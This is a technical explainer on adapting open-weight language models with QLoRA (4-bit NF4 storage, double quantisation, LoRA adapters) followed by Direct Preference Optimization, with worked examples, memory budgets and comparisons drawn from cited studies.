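# QLoRA fine-tuning followed by Direct Preference Optimization: how the two phases work, how they are joined, and what the resulting model guarantees

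## The two phases and the ideas they rest on

QLoRA fine-tuning followed by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a low-cost way to adapt an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download) to a particular task or style of answering. In the first phase, a practitioner compresses the pretrained model to about 4 bits per weight, freezes it, and trains small added matrices (adapters) on example answers. In the second, the practitioner trains further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. QLoRA supplies the compression and the adapters, and DPO supplies the rule for learning from the pairs. Both methods appeared in May 2023. Together they allow this kind of training to run on a single graphics card (GPU), where a large model would otherwise need many.

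### Language models as distributions over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y to any prompt x. This distribution is usually written π(y | x) and called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines in this way.

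Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For an answer of n tokens:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30, which is the natural logarithm of 0.1. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-probability of about −44.6, even though every token is likely. Log-probability alone is therefore a poor guide to quality, and DPO uses it only in comparisons, mainly between two models' log-probabilities for the same answer.

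Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a developer adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of the next token across a very large body of text. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, according to *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not yet answer well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should have knowledge of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers.

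Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same exercise on a much smaller and more deliberate dataset, in which each prompt comes with an example answer. The loss for one example, as *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) writes it, is the negative log-probability of that answer:

L_SFT = −log π(y | x)

Training lowers the loss by making the example's tokens more probable. The three-token answer above has a loss of 2.30, which drops to 1.61 if training raises the probability of its last token from 0.25 to 0.5. The formula contains only one answer per prompt and has no term for a worse answer that the model should avoid.

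One more tool is necessary, a measure of how far training has moved a model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the policy with a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually a copy from before the training in question:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all answers y

If a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each 50% while the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a true distance, though it is zero only when the two distributions agree. A real model has too many possible answers to sum over, so in practice one estimates the divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the log-ratio, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), which is also the building block of DPO.

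### What full fine-tuning costs in memory

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and on a single machine memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The GPU has to hold several numbers for each weight. In the slides for their method, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues count 12 bytes per weight, as follows.

| In memory during training | Purpose | Bytes per weight | For 65 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
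| Weights | The model itself, at 16 bits | 2 | 130 GB |
| Gradients | How the loss changes with each weight | 2 | 130 GB |
| Optimiser states | Two running averages per weight, which the standard Adam optimiser uses to set the size of each step | 8 | 520 GB |
| Activations | Intermediate results of the forward pass, necessary for computing the gradients | No fixed figure | Grows with the number and width of layers, text length and batch size |

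The fixed rows add up to 780 GB, which explains why *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model at more than 780 GB. The total is higher when the training set-up also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, as many do for numerical stability. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) includes this copy and counts 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for a model of only 8 billion parameters, before any activations. The largest consumer card they mention has 32 GB.

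Activations are the easiest part to shrink. Yang and Wen estimate that recomputing them during the gradient calculation, instead of storing them all, saves more than 80% of their memory for about 30% more computation. To shrink the gradients and optimiser states, Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) in their June 2021 paper, *LoRA*. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only a pair of small matrices beside each chosen weight matrix, so only the small matrices had gradients and optimiser states. This cut training memory for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

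Almost all of the remaining memory holds the frozen model, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at 2 bytes each. QLoRA reduces this by storing the frozen weights in a 4-bit format, NF4, which lets a 65-billion-parameter model fit into less than 48 GB, the capacity of one professional GPU.

Yang and Wen get past the barrier without adapters. They keep full fine-tuning and move the model layer by layer between the GPU and ordinary computer memory, which let them train models of more than 123 billion parameters on a single consumer card. They consider LoRA too weak a substitute for full fine-tuning in many cases. But their approach needs a lot of ordinary memory (256 GB for models of up to 24 billion parameters at full speed), and the hardware for QLoRA is still cheaper.

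### What example answers teach and what pairs add

SFT could in principle be the only phase needed, if somebody wrote enough perfect answers. It is the natural place to start because it teaches the model what an answer should look like. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training sequences, all of which begin with SFT because the model has to put an option number where the answer belongs before any later stage or evaluation can work.

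However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A comparison also records which answer is better, even when both have the right format and sound plausible, and a single example lacks this information.

A project on dental records shows what each phase contributes to the combined pipeline. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, set out to extract 19 kinds of fact from clinical notes that could not leave the institution. They trained on 200 annotated notes, using QLoRA in both phases, and tested on another 1,000. After SFT, their best model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, found more of the true items but also extracted more false ones. Recall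 (the share of true items that the model finds) rose from 0.762 to 0.895, while precision (the share of its finds that are correct) fell from 0.798 to 0.616.

The team then built preference pairs from the SFT model's mistakes, with the human annotation as the chosen answer and the model's error as the rejected one. After DPO, precision was 0.948 and recall was 0.794. The F1 score, which balances the two, was 0.780 before training, 0.730 after SFT and 0.864 after DPO. Chuang and colleagues describe the recall gains as largely preserved, which seems too favorable, since this model lost about three quarters of its gain and two others ended with lower recall than they had before any training. In a fourth model, gemma-2-9b-it, F1 fell from 0.604 to 0.020 after DPO. The study had no run with DPO alone, so its results don't show how much the SFT phase contributed to the final score.

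*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives better evidence that pairs add information beyond what the good answers provide alone. Further SFT on answers from a strong outside model, Qwen3 32B, made an SFT model worse. DPO still helped when each answer from Qwen3 32B was paired with one from a far weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a coding benchmark, but fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on a test of following precise instructions.

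### The three-step route that DPO shortens

Training on comparisons is older than DPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developers began with SFT, then trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

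The reinforcement-learning step maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the SFT model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data, and because a policy that drifts too far can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

None of this takes much computation compared with pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO on the largest InstructGPT models, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The route's bigger drawbacks are that it is complicated and often unstable. It involves several models at once, and the policy has to generate new answers throughout training.

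DPO reduces the three steps to two by replacing the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a simple classification loss on a fixed set of preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption about how preferences arise, this loss can be used to optimise the same KL-penalised objective. SFT remains the first step, and the model it produces normally serves as the reference model.

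### Storage and loss as separate choices

Since QLoRA and DPO arrived in the same month and so often appear together, it is easy to take them for parts of one method. They concern different things. Write W₀ for the frozen base weights and Δ(θ) for the change that adapters with parameters θ produce. Training then means

minimise L(π) over θ, where the policy π has weights W₀ + Δ(θ)

QLoRA specifies how to store W₀ and what form Δ can take. This parameterisation determines which models training can reach, while the loss L, whether SFT or DPO, determines which of them counts as best. Hu and colleagues remark that LoRA makes no assumption about the training objective, and the same is true of QLoRA. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026), a study of mental-health text classification, treats the parameterisation and the loss as independent settings, running DPO and two other preference losses with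 both LoRA and QLoRA.

QLoRA and DPO can each be used without the other. Dettmers and colleagues trained their Guanaco chatbots with QLoRA using only example answers, while *EngGPT2* (2026) followed SFT with a DPO-type stage that updated all the weights. SFT can also be skipped. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) ran DPO directly on GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, though OpenAI had already post-trained that model. Distinguishing the parameterisation from the loss helps diagnose problems. A shortage of memory is a matter of parameterisation, while a chosen answer losing probability during the second phase is primarily a matter of the loss.

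The full combination appeals mostly to individuals and small teams with their own data and little hardware, like the dental group. *LLUMI* (2026), a writing assistant for mental-health support, was built in a similar way. Its developers trained a LoRA adapter on Mistral-7B with SFT, merged it into the model, and trained a new adapter with DPO.

Model developers also use DPO as one stage of longer training pipelines. Meta applied it to Llama 3 after SFT (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), and *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual components of current post-training. Their order varies. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through DPO before reinforcement learning. According to Mistral's January 2026 report, the reasoning versions of Ministral 3 went through reinforcement learning first and finished with Online DPO, a variant that draws its pairs from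 the current policy during training. The instruction-following versions went through only SFT and then Online DPO.

For someone with one GPU, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose an open-weight model, store its weights in 4 bits and freeze them.
2. Attach LoRA adapters and train them on example answers with the SFT loss.
3. Fix the reference model, normally the model that came out of step 2.
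4. Collect preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.
5. Train adapters on the pairs with the DPO loss.
6. Merge the adapters into the base weights or keep them as a separate file, and test the model in the form in which it will run.

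## Compressing and freezing the base model

QLoRA stores each of the base model's billions of weights in 4 bits, which can represent only 16 values. Crude rounding to 16 values ruins the model, so QLoRA reduces the error by choosing values that match the distribution of the weights and rescaling them for each small group of weights.

### Rounding in blocks of 64

The software treats each weight matrix as one long row of numbers, cuts the row into blocks of 64, and handles each block separately:

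1. Find the largest absolute value in the block, M.
2. Divide all 64 weights by M, so that they lie between −1 and 1.
3. Replace each result with the nearest of the 16 NF4 levels, and store the level's position in the list as a 4-bit code.
4. Store M, the block's scale, next to the codes.

To recover a weight, the software looks up the level and multiplies it by M. These are the levels that Dettmers and colleagues list, to four decimal places:

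−1, −0.6962, −0.5251, −0.3949, −0.2844, −0.1848, −0.0911, 0, 0.0796, 0.1609, 0.2461, 0.3379, 0.4407, 0.5626, 0.7230, 1

Suppose the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, and the block contains a weight of 0.020. Dividing by 0.08 gives 0.25, and the nearest level is 0.2461. Counting from zero, this is level 10, so the stored code is 1010 in binary. The recovered weight is 0.2461 × 0.08, or about 0.0197, which is 1.6% too small. Many weights have larger percentage errors. For example, a weight of 0.016 in the same block scales to 0.20, rounds to 0.1609 and is recovered as 0.0129, which is about 20% too small.

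The blocks are small to limit the effect of outliers. If the block also held a weight of 0.8, the scale would be ten times larger, and the weight of 0.020 would be scaled to 0.025. It would then round to 0, as would every other positive weight below about 0.032. A single outlier could do this to millions of weights if the whole matrix shared one scale, but in a block of 64 it affects at most 63 others.

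This compression needs no sample text, because the 16 levels are the same for every model. Some other methods run sample text through the model to see which weights matter most. These methods are typically more accurate, according to *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (Blumenberg, Graave and Fingscheidt, 2025), but they take more time and memory.

### Where the 16 levels come from

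The levels are closer together near zero because most weights in a trained network are there, roughly following a normal distribution centred on zero. Dettmers and colleagues checked this on LLaMA 7B with a statistical test that would reject 5% of truly normal samples by chance. It rejected 7.5% of the model's units, so the weights are close to normally distributed, but not exactly.

A quantile of a distribution is the value below which a given share of it lies. Evenly spaced shares of a normal distribution give quantiles that crowd together in the middle and spread out at the ends, which is the pattern NF4 needs. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, sets out the recipe in QLoRA's released code:

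1. Set δ = ½ (1/32 + 1/30), which is about 0.0323. This keeps the outermost shares away from 0 and 1, where the quantiles are infinite.
2. For the negative side, take 8 evenly spaced shares from δ to 0.5.
3. For the positive side, take 9 evenly spaced shares from 0.5 to 1 − δ.
4. Convert each share to its quantile in the standard normal distribution. The share 0.5 gives 0 on both sides, so drop one copy, leaving 16 values.
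5. Divide them all by the largest, 1.848, so that they run from −1 to 1.

In the worked example, the positive shares rise in steps of (0.9677 − 0.5) / 8, or 0.0585, so the third share above the middle is 0.6754. Its quantile is 0.4548, and dividing that by 1.848 gives the level, 0.2461.

The formula printed in the QLoRA paper does not produce these numbers. In *Gaussian distributed weights for LLMs*, Cook (2026) tried several interpretations of the formula, but none gave a close match. He then reverse-engineered the levels and found that they depend on a constant, 0.9677083, which he calls a mystery. This constant is the 1 − δ in Yoshida's recipe.

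NF4 has seven negative levels, zero, and eight positive levels. The numbers of negative and positive levels differ because a symmetric set of 16 would not include zero, so zero would have to round to a small positive or negative number. Dettmers and colleagues wanted to represent padding and other zero entries exactly.

Blumenberg and colleagues designed their own set of levels and measured the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B with and without a level at exactly zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 8 tokens. The model's perplexity was 8.81 when the levels could fall anywhere and 8.57 when one of them had to be zero. Fixing −1 and 1 as well, which preserves the largest weight in each block, lowered it to 8.51. Each constraint slightly increased the average rounding error,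 so the average error is an imperfect guide to how well a compressed model works.

NF4's levels work well, but the theory behind them is flawed. Dettmers and colleagues call NF4 information-theoretically optimal for normally distributed weights, on the grounds that each level represents an equal share of them. Yoshida showed that the shares are unequal, ranging from about 2% to 9% in LLaMA-13B instead of 6.25% each. Dividing the weights by their block's maximum also changes their distribution by an amount that depends on the block size, so no single set of levels can be best for all sizes. In blocks of 4,096, typically fewer than 1% of the weights would use the top two levels. But when Yoshida built sets of levels that were used equally, they performed worse than NF4. His other alternative, which minimises the average absolute error, was no better overall at the default block size of 64.

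### Double quantisation

The scales also take up memory. Storing one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, which increases the memory used by the 4-bit codes by an eighth. Larger blocks would reduce this overhead but make rounding less precise.

Double quantisation compresses the scales instead. The software takes 256 of them at a time, subtracts their mean (they are all positive, so this centres them on zero), and rounds each to 8 bits. Each group of 256 needs a 32-bit scale of its own, which now serves 256 × 64 = 16,384 weights. The overhead becomes

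8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.125 + 0.002 = 0.127 bits per weight

and the total is 4.127 bits. The saving of 0.373 bits sounds trivial, but it comes to about 3 GB for a model with 65 billion weights, which can decide whether the model fits on a particular card.

### How much the choice of levels matters

Dettmers and colleagues compared NF4 with other 4-bit formats on models from four families (OPT, BLOOM, LLaMA and Pythia), ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They compressed each model and, without further training, measured its perplexity on web text.

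| 4-bit format | Spacing of the levels | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Int4 | Even | 34.34 |
| Float4 (E2M1) | Wider away from zero, with 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit | 31.07 |
| Float4 (E3M0) | Each level double the one before, with 3 exponent bits | 29.48 |
| NF4 with double quantisation | Normal quantiles | 27.41 |

NF4 gives 20% lower perplexity than evenly spaced levels and 7% lower than the better floating-point format. All four formats use 4 bits per code, so most of the improvement must come from where the levels are placed. NF4 had the lowest perplexity even with its scales rounded to 8 bits by double quantisation, so that rounding cannot have done much harm.

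The comparison has no 16-bit row, so it does not show how much NF4 itself degrades the model. Blumenberg and colleagues measured this for some newer models. With NF4, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B on Wikipedia text rose from 10.12 to 10.72, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 54.0% to 52.3%. For Qwen2.5 3B, perplexity hardly changed on Wikipedia text but rose from 5.91 to 7.16 on another dataset, LAMBADA. The case for QLoRA depends on how much of this loss fine-tuning recovers in the first training phase.

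### Training through weights that never change

GPUs cannot multiply by NF4 codes directly. Each time a layer runs, the software recovers the block scales from their 8-bit form, looks up the levels, and writes out the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with roughly the range of a 32-bit number. Writing Ŵ for the expanded weights and X for the layer's input, the output is

Y = XŴ + the adapter's contribution

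The expanded copy can then be discarded, so the full 16-bit model never has to be in memory at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest matrix inside a layer has 58.7 million weights, so its temporary 16-bit copy takes about 117 MB.

The backward pass computes the gradients, starting from the output and moving toward the input. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, an ordinary layer uses it twice:

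- GŴᵀ is the gradient for the layer's input, which goes on to the layer before.
- XᵀG is the gradient for the weights, which the optimiser uses to update them.

QLoRA computes the gradient with respect to each frozen layer's input but skips the gradient with respect to its weights. It needs the input gradients because the adapters in early layers learn only from gradients passed back through all the later layers. The software therefore has to expand the frozen weights again during the backward pass, and once more if it saves memory by recomputing the activations. It computes the adapters' gradients and updates in 16 bits.

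Rounding normally makes training difficult because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero. QLoRA avoids this problem by fixing the codes before training starts, which makes Ŵ a constant. If the output gradient is 2, the weight from the worked example passes 2 × 0.0197 = 0.0394 back to the input, instead of the 0.0400 that the original weight would pass. The adapters therefore learn to work with the rounded model rather than the original, which matters when they are merged.

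Updating the 4-bit weights would achieve little at the usual learning rates. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) measured this in a model stored in NVFP4, a newer 4-bit format. A stored code changes only if an update moves the weight past the midpoint between two levels. In one group of layers, 99.9% of the updates covered less than 0.7% of the distance needed, so the codes did not change. Fine-tuning consists of many small changes that need enough precision to accumulate, and in QLoRA they accumulate in the 16-bit adapters.

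### A memory budget for an 8-billion-parameter model

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Each layer contains four attention matrices with 41.9 million weights in total and three feed-forward matrices with 176.2 million, so the linear layers hold 32 × 218.1 million = 6.98 billion weights. Another 1.05 billion are in two large tables, one that turns each of 128,256 possible tokens into 4,096 numbers and one that turns the final 4,096 numbers into a score for each token. The usual software leaves both tables in 16 bits.

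For training on one text of 2,048 tokens at a time, with adapters of rank 16 on every linear layer, the main items are:

| Item | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers in NF4 | 6.98 billion × 4.127 bits | 3.60 GB |
| Embedding and output tables | 1.05 billion × 16 bits | 2.10 GB |
| Adapters, their gradients and optimiser states | 42 million × 12 bytes | 0.50 GB |
| Saved input of each layer | 2,048 tokens × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes | 0.54 GB |
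| Output scores | 2,048 tokens × 128,256 scores × 4 bytes | 1.05 GB |
| Total | | 7.79 GB |

The frozen model takes up 5.7 GB, compared with 16.1 GB if everything were in 16 bits. This is more than the 4 GB that 8 billion weights would need at 4 bits each, because the two tables, which hold 13% of the weights, make up 37% of the compressed model. *QeRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with compressed models, lists similar measured sizes for Qwen2.5-7B, at 15.2 GB in 16 bits and 5.7 GB in NF4.

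The last two items are activations, which grow in proportion to the number of tokens. With four texts at a time they would need 6.4 GB, more than the model itself. The output scores are the larger part, though some training software avoids storing them all by computing the loss in pieces. The budget also assumes gradient checkpointing, which keeps only each layer's input and recomputes the other activations when they are needed. For LLaMA 7B on a text of 512 tokens, Dettmers and colleagues estimated that this reduces the gradients of the adapters' inputs from 567 MB to 18 MB, compared with 26 MB for the adapters and 5,048 MB for the compressed model. The lower figure leaves out attention and seems to count only one layer at a time, since LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and 567/18 is about 32.

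A practical memory estimate should therefore add a few gigabytes to the total for attention and software overhead. An 8-billion-parameter model still fits comfortably on a 16 GB card with short texts. The *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* from Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, gives a figure of 24 GB for QLoRA training of a 27-billion-parameter model, whose weights alone would take 54 GB in 16 bits.

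Memory use is also uneven, and one batch with an unusually long text can exceed the card's limit and end a run that has worked for hours. QLoRA guards against this with a paged optimiser, which uses an NVIDIA feature that moves data automatically between the GPU and ordinary computer memory. When the GPU runs short of memory, the optimiser states move out, and they return when needed to update the adapters. Dettmers and colleagues call paging critical for training 33- and 65-billion-parameter models on cards with 24 and 48 GB. They found no slowdown for a 65-billion-parameter model at a batch size of 16, but they did not measure how much frequent paging slows training. In the 8B budget the optimiser states take up only about 0.3 GB, so moving them frees little memory, and a shorter maximum text length is the better remedy.

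### Whether NF4 is still the usual choice

NF4 is more than three years old but is still the default for this kind of training. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, the documentation for a widely used training library, recommends it over the 4-bit floating-point alternative, with bfloat16 for computation. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes the same combination of NF4, double quantisation and paged optimisers that Dettmers and colleagues published. The bitsandbytes library, which implements NF4, has versions for AMD and Intel GPUs as well as NVIDIA's, according to Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes documentation*.

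Better sets of levels exist, but the improvement is small. Blumenberg and colleagues chose levels to minimise the squared error of the recovered weights. They also divided each block by its largest weight with the sign included. The largest weight then always becomes 1, so −1 no longer needs its own level. They kept outliers in 16 bits. Together, these three changes lowered the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B from 8.53 to 8.43 and that of Mistral 7B from 8.90 to 8.87. Most people have little reason to leave a format that every tool supports for a gain of about 1% or less.

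NF4's more serious competitors are formats that hardware can use directly. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, have circuits that multiply numbers in MXFP4 and NVFP4, as *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes. Both formats use the E2M1 levels from the data-type test (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign) but have smaller blocks than NF4.

| Format | Block size | Scale | Bits per weight |
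|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 with double quantisation | 64 | 8 bits per block, 32 bits per 256 blocks | 4.127 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 8 bits per block, powers of two only | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8-bit floating point per block, 32 bits per matrix | 4.5 |

A block of 16 is less likely to contain an outlier, which makes up for the cruder levels. *QeRL* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems after compression alone. The model scored 76.3% in 16 bits, 73.4% in NVFP4, 71.3% in MXFP4 and 70.5% in NF4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers used sample text to calibrate the two newer formats but not NF4.

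Blackwell GPUs multiply in 4 bits only when both the weights and the activations are in 4 bits, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models. QLoRA keeps its activations in 16 bits, so it can't use the fast 4-bit circuits. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well lowered one K2-Horizon model's average score on three benchmarks by 0.74 points, while 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations barely lowered it.

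Newer formats have changed where the frozen model comes from. Developers now release some models in 4 bits, and until recently practitioners had to expand such a model before training adapters on it. Since October 2026, Unsloth's software can train adapters directly on the original packed weights in NVFP4, MXFP4 or INT4. According to Releasebot's *Unsloth Release Notes* (2026), this reduced peak memory for the NVFP4 version of Qwen3.8-27B from 72.9 GB to 40.2 GB. That is well above the 24 GB in Unsloth's guide, although the two figures may assume different text lengths and batch sizes. For ordinary QLoRA on this model, the guide still recommends starting from a bitsandbytes 4-bit version and converting the result to NVFP4 or another format afterwards.

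### What the compression costs

QLoRA's most visible drawback is slower training, because every pass through a layer requires unpacking codes and looking up levels, which 16-bit LoRA doesn't need. *QeRL* measured complete training steps on an H100 and found that QLoRA ran at 0.7 to 0.9 times the speed of 16-bit LoRA, while the same training with NVFP4 ran at 1.2 to 1.5 times the 16-bit speed. NVFP4 was faster even without 4-bit multiplication, because its codes are easier to unpack than QLoRA's and there is less data to read from memory than with 16-bit weights.

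Those measurements come from reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes to generating answers one token at a time. Each step expands every weight to produce a single token for each answer in the batch. SFT and DPO process whole texts at once, so one expansion is enough for thousands of tokens, and the relative slowdown should be smaller. The slowdown also depends on the software. Unsloth reported up to 25% faster QLoRA training after an update in November 2026.

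Software also determines whether NVFP4 is an option. *QeRL* used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a single H100. But in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, the program that ran the model had NVFP4 routines only for Blackwell GPUs. On an H100, it expanded the weights to 16 bits on loading, so the model took up 64 GB again. The project switched to NF4, which matched 16-bit LoRA on all five of its benchmarks.

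Rounding also harms some models more than others. Unsloth advises against 4-bit QLoRA for the whole Qwen3.5 family because the compressed models differ from the originals more than usual. It recommends 16-bit training for the mixture-of-experts versions, which send each token through only some of their weights, partly because of limitations in bitsandbytes. Comparing the compressed model with the 16-bit original on a few test prompts before training is worthwhile, since the adapters will be trained on top of the rounded weights.

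## The first phase: training adapters on example answers

The 4-bit weights never change, so the adapters must hold everything the model learns from the example answers. The practitioner decides how large the adapters are, which matrices get one, and how fast to train them. With sensible choices and a few thousand examples, the model usually performs nearly as well as it would after full fine-tuning, though the evidence for large models stored in 4 bits is less direct than the QLoRA paper suggests.

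### How an adapter changes a weight matrix

Take a frozen matrix Ŵ that turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers. Its adapter consists of a matrix A, with r rows and d_in columns, and a matrix B, with d_out rows and r columns. With the adapter attached, the layer behaves as if its weights were

W′ = Ŵ + (α/r)BA

The practitioner chooses the rank r and the scaling factor α before training. The software never has to build the full-sized product BA. For an input vector x, it computes

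y = Ŵx + (α/r)B(Ax)

so A condenses the input to r numbers and B spreads them over the d_out outputs. If Ŵ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 each, which together is less than 1% as many.

The low rank limits the changes an adapter can make. Every row of BA is a weighted sum of the r rows of A. Suppose r = 1, A is (1, 2), and B holds 3 and 1. Then BA has the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). Whatever values training finds, every row of a rank-1 product is a multiple of A's single row. A rank-1 adapter therefore can't add 1 to the top-left and bottom-right weights of a 2×2 matrix and leave the other two unchanged. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a low-rank matrix can approximate most of the changes fine-tuning needs.

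A starts with random values and B starts with zeros. BA is then zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model, as Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, point out. In QLoRA this means the rounded model, not the 16-bit original. The reason for zeroing only one of the two matrices is in their gradients. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, then

gradient for B = (α/r) · g(Ax)ᵀ

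gradient for A = (α/r) · (Bᵀg)xᵀ

If A and B were both zero, both gradients would be zero and training could never start. With only B at zero, the first step changes B alone, and A starts to change once B is nonzero. Learning therefore speeds up as B grows. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, gives this as a reason to use a higher learning rate for very short runs.

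### Rank, α and the choice of layers

At rank 16, the adapters for the seven linear matrices in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B have these sizes:

| Matrices in a layer | Inputs → outputs | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output (attention) | 4,096 → 4,096 | 2 × 131,072 |
| Key and value (attention) | 4,096 → 1,024 | 2 × 81,920 |
| Gate and up (feed-forward) | 4,096 → 14,336 | 2 × 294,912 |
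| Down (feed-forward) | 14,336 → 4,096 | 294,912 |
| One layer | | 1,310,720 |
| All 32 layers | | 41,943,040 |

The 42 million adapter parameters equal about 0.5% of the model's 8 billion parameters. Their number grows in proportion to the rank, and so does the memory they need. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, recommends rank 256 for SFT. On this model, that would mean 671 million adapter parameters, which need 8.1 GB at 12 bytes each. The frozen model takes up 5.7 GB, so the recommendation doesn't suit someone who chose QLoRA to save memory.

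Most small projects need far less. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives a very rough rule that the adapters should have at least as many parameters as the dataset has answer tokens. By this rule, 42 million parameters are enough for 210,000 answers of 200 tokens each. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from real customer tasks and found that rank had little effect. Compared with rank 64, rank 16 raised the loss on held-out examples by 0.003 to 0.006 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms), rank 32 raised it by less than 0.003, and rank 128 lowered it by less than 0.001 at best. Dettmers and colleagues found that rank had no effect once every linear layer had an adapter.

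The factor α/r keeps updates at a similar size when the rank changes. BA is a sum of r terms, each the product of one column of B and the matching row of A. At the first training step, the expected change is the same for every term, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average that doesn't depend on the rank. This explains why the best learning rate in the Thinking Machines Lab experiments changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

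Advice on α conflicts. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, cite earlier experiments in favour of α = 2r, because a high-rank adapter with a constant α may use only a few of its dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best α at rank 64 was 32, half the rank. Hugging Face recommends twice the rank in its documentation but gives examples with a rank of 32 and an α of 16.

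*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) proposes much larger values, around 256√r, or 1,024 at rank 16, combined with the low learning rates of full fine-tuning. The argument starts from what one training step does to the product:

change in BA = B·ΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA

The first two terms follow the gradient, while the last is a by-product that may not reduce the loss. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first two terms but quadruples the last, whereas doubling α doubles all three. A large α with a small learning rate therefore keeps the by-product small relative to the other terms. On a set of reasoning benchmarks, this combination raised the average score from 40.9 to 42.8 at rank 256 but made no difference at rank 64. At the ranks that fit on one GPU, leaving α at 32 and tuning the learning rate is simpler and probably works almost as well.

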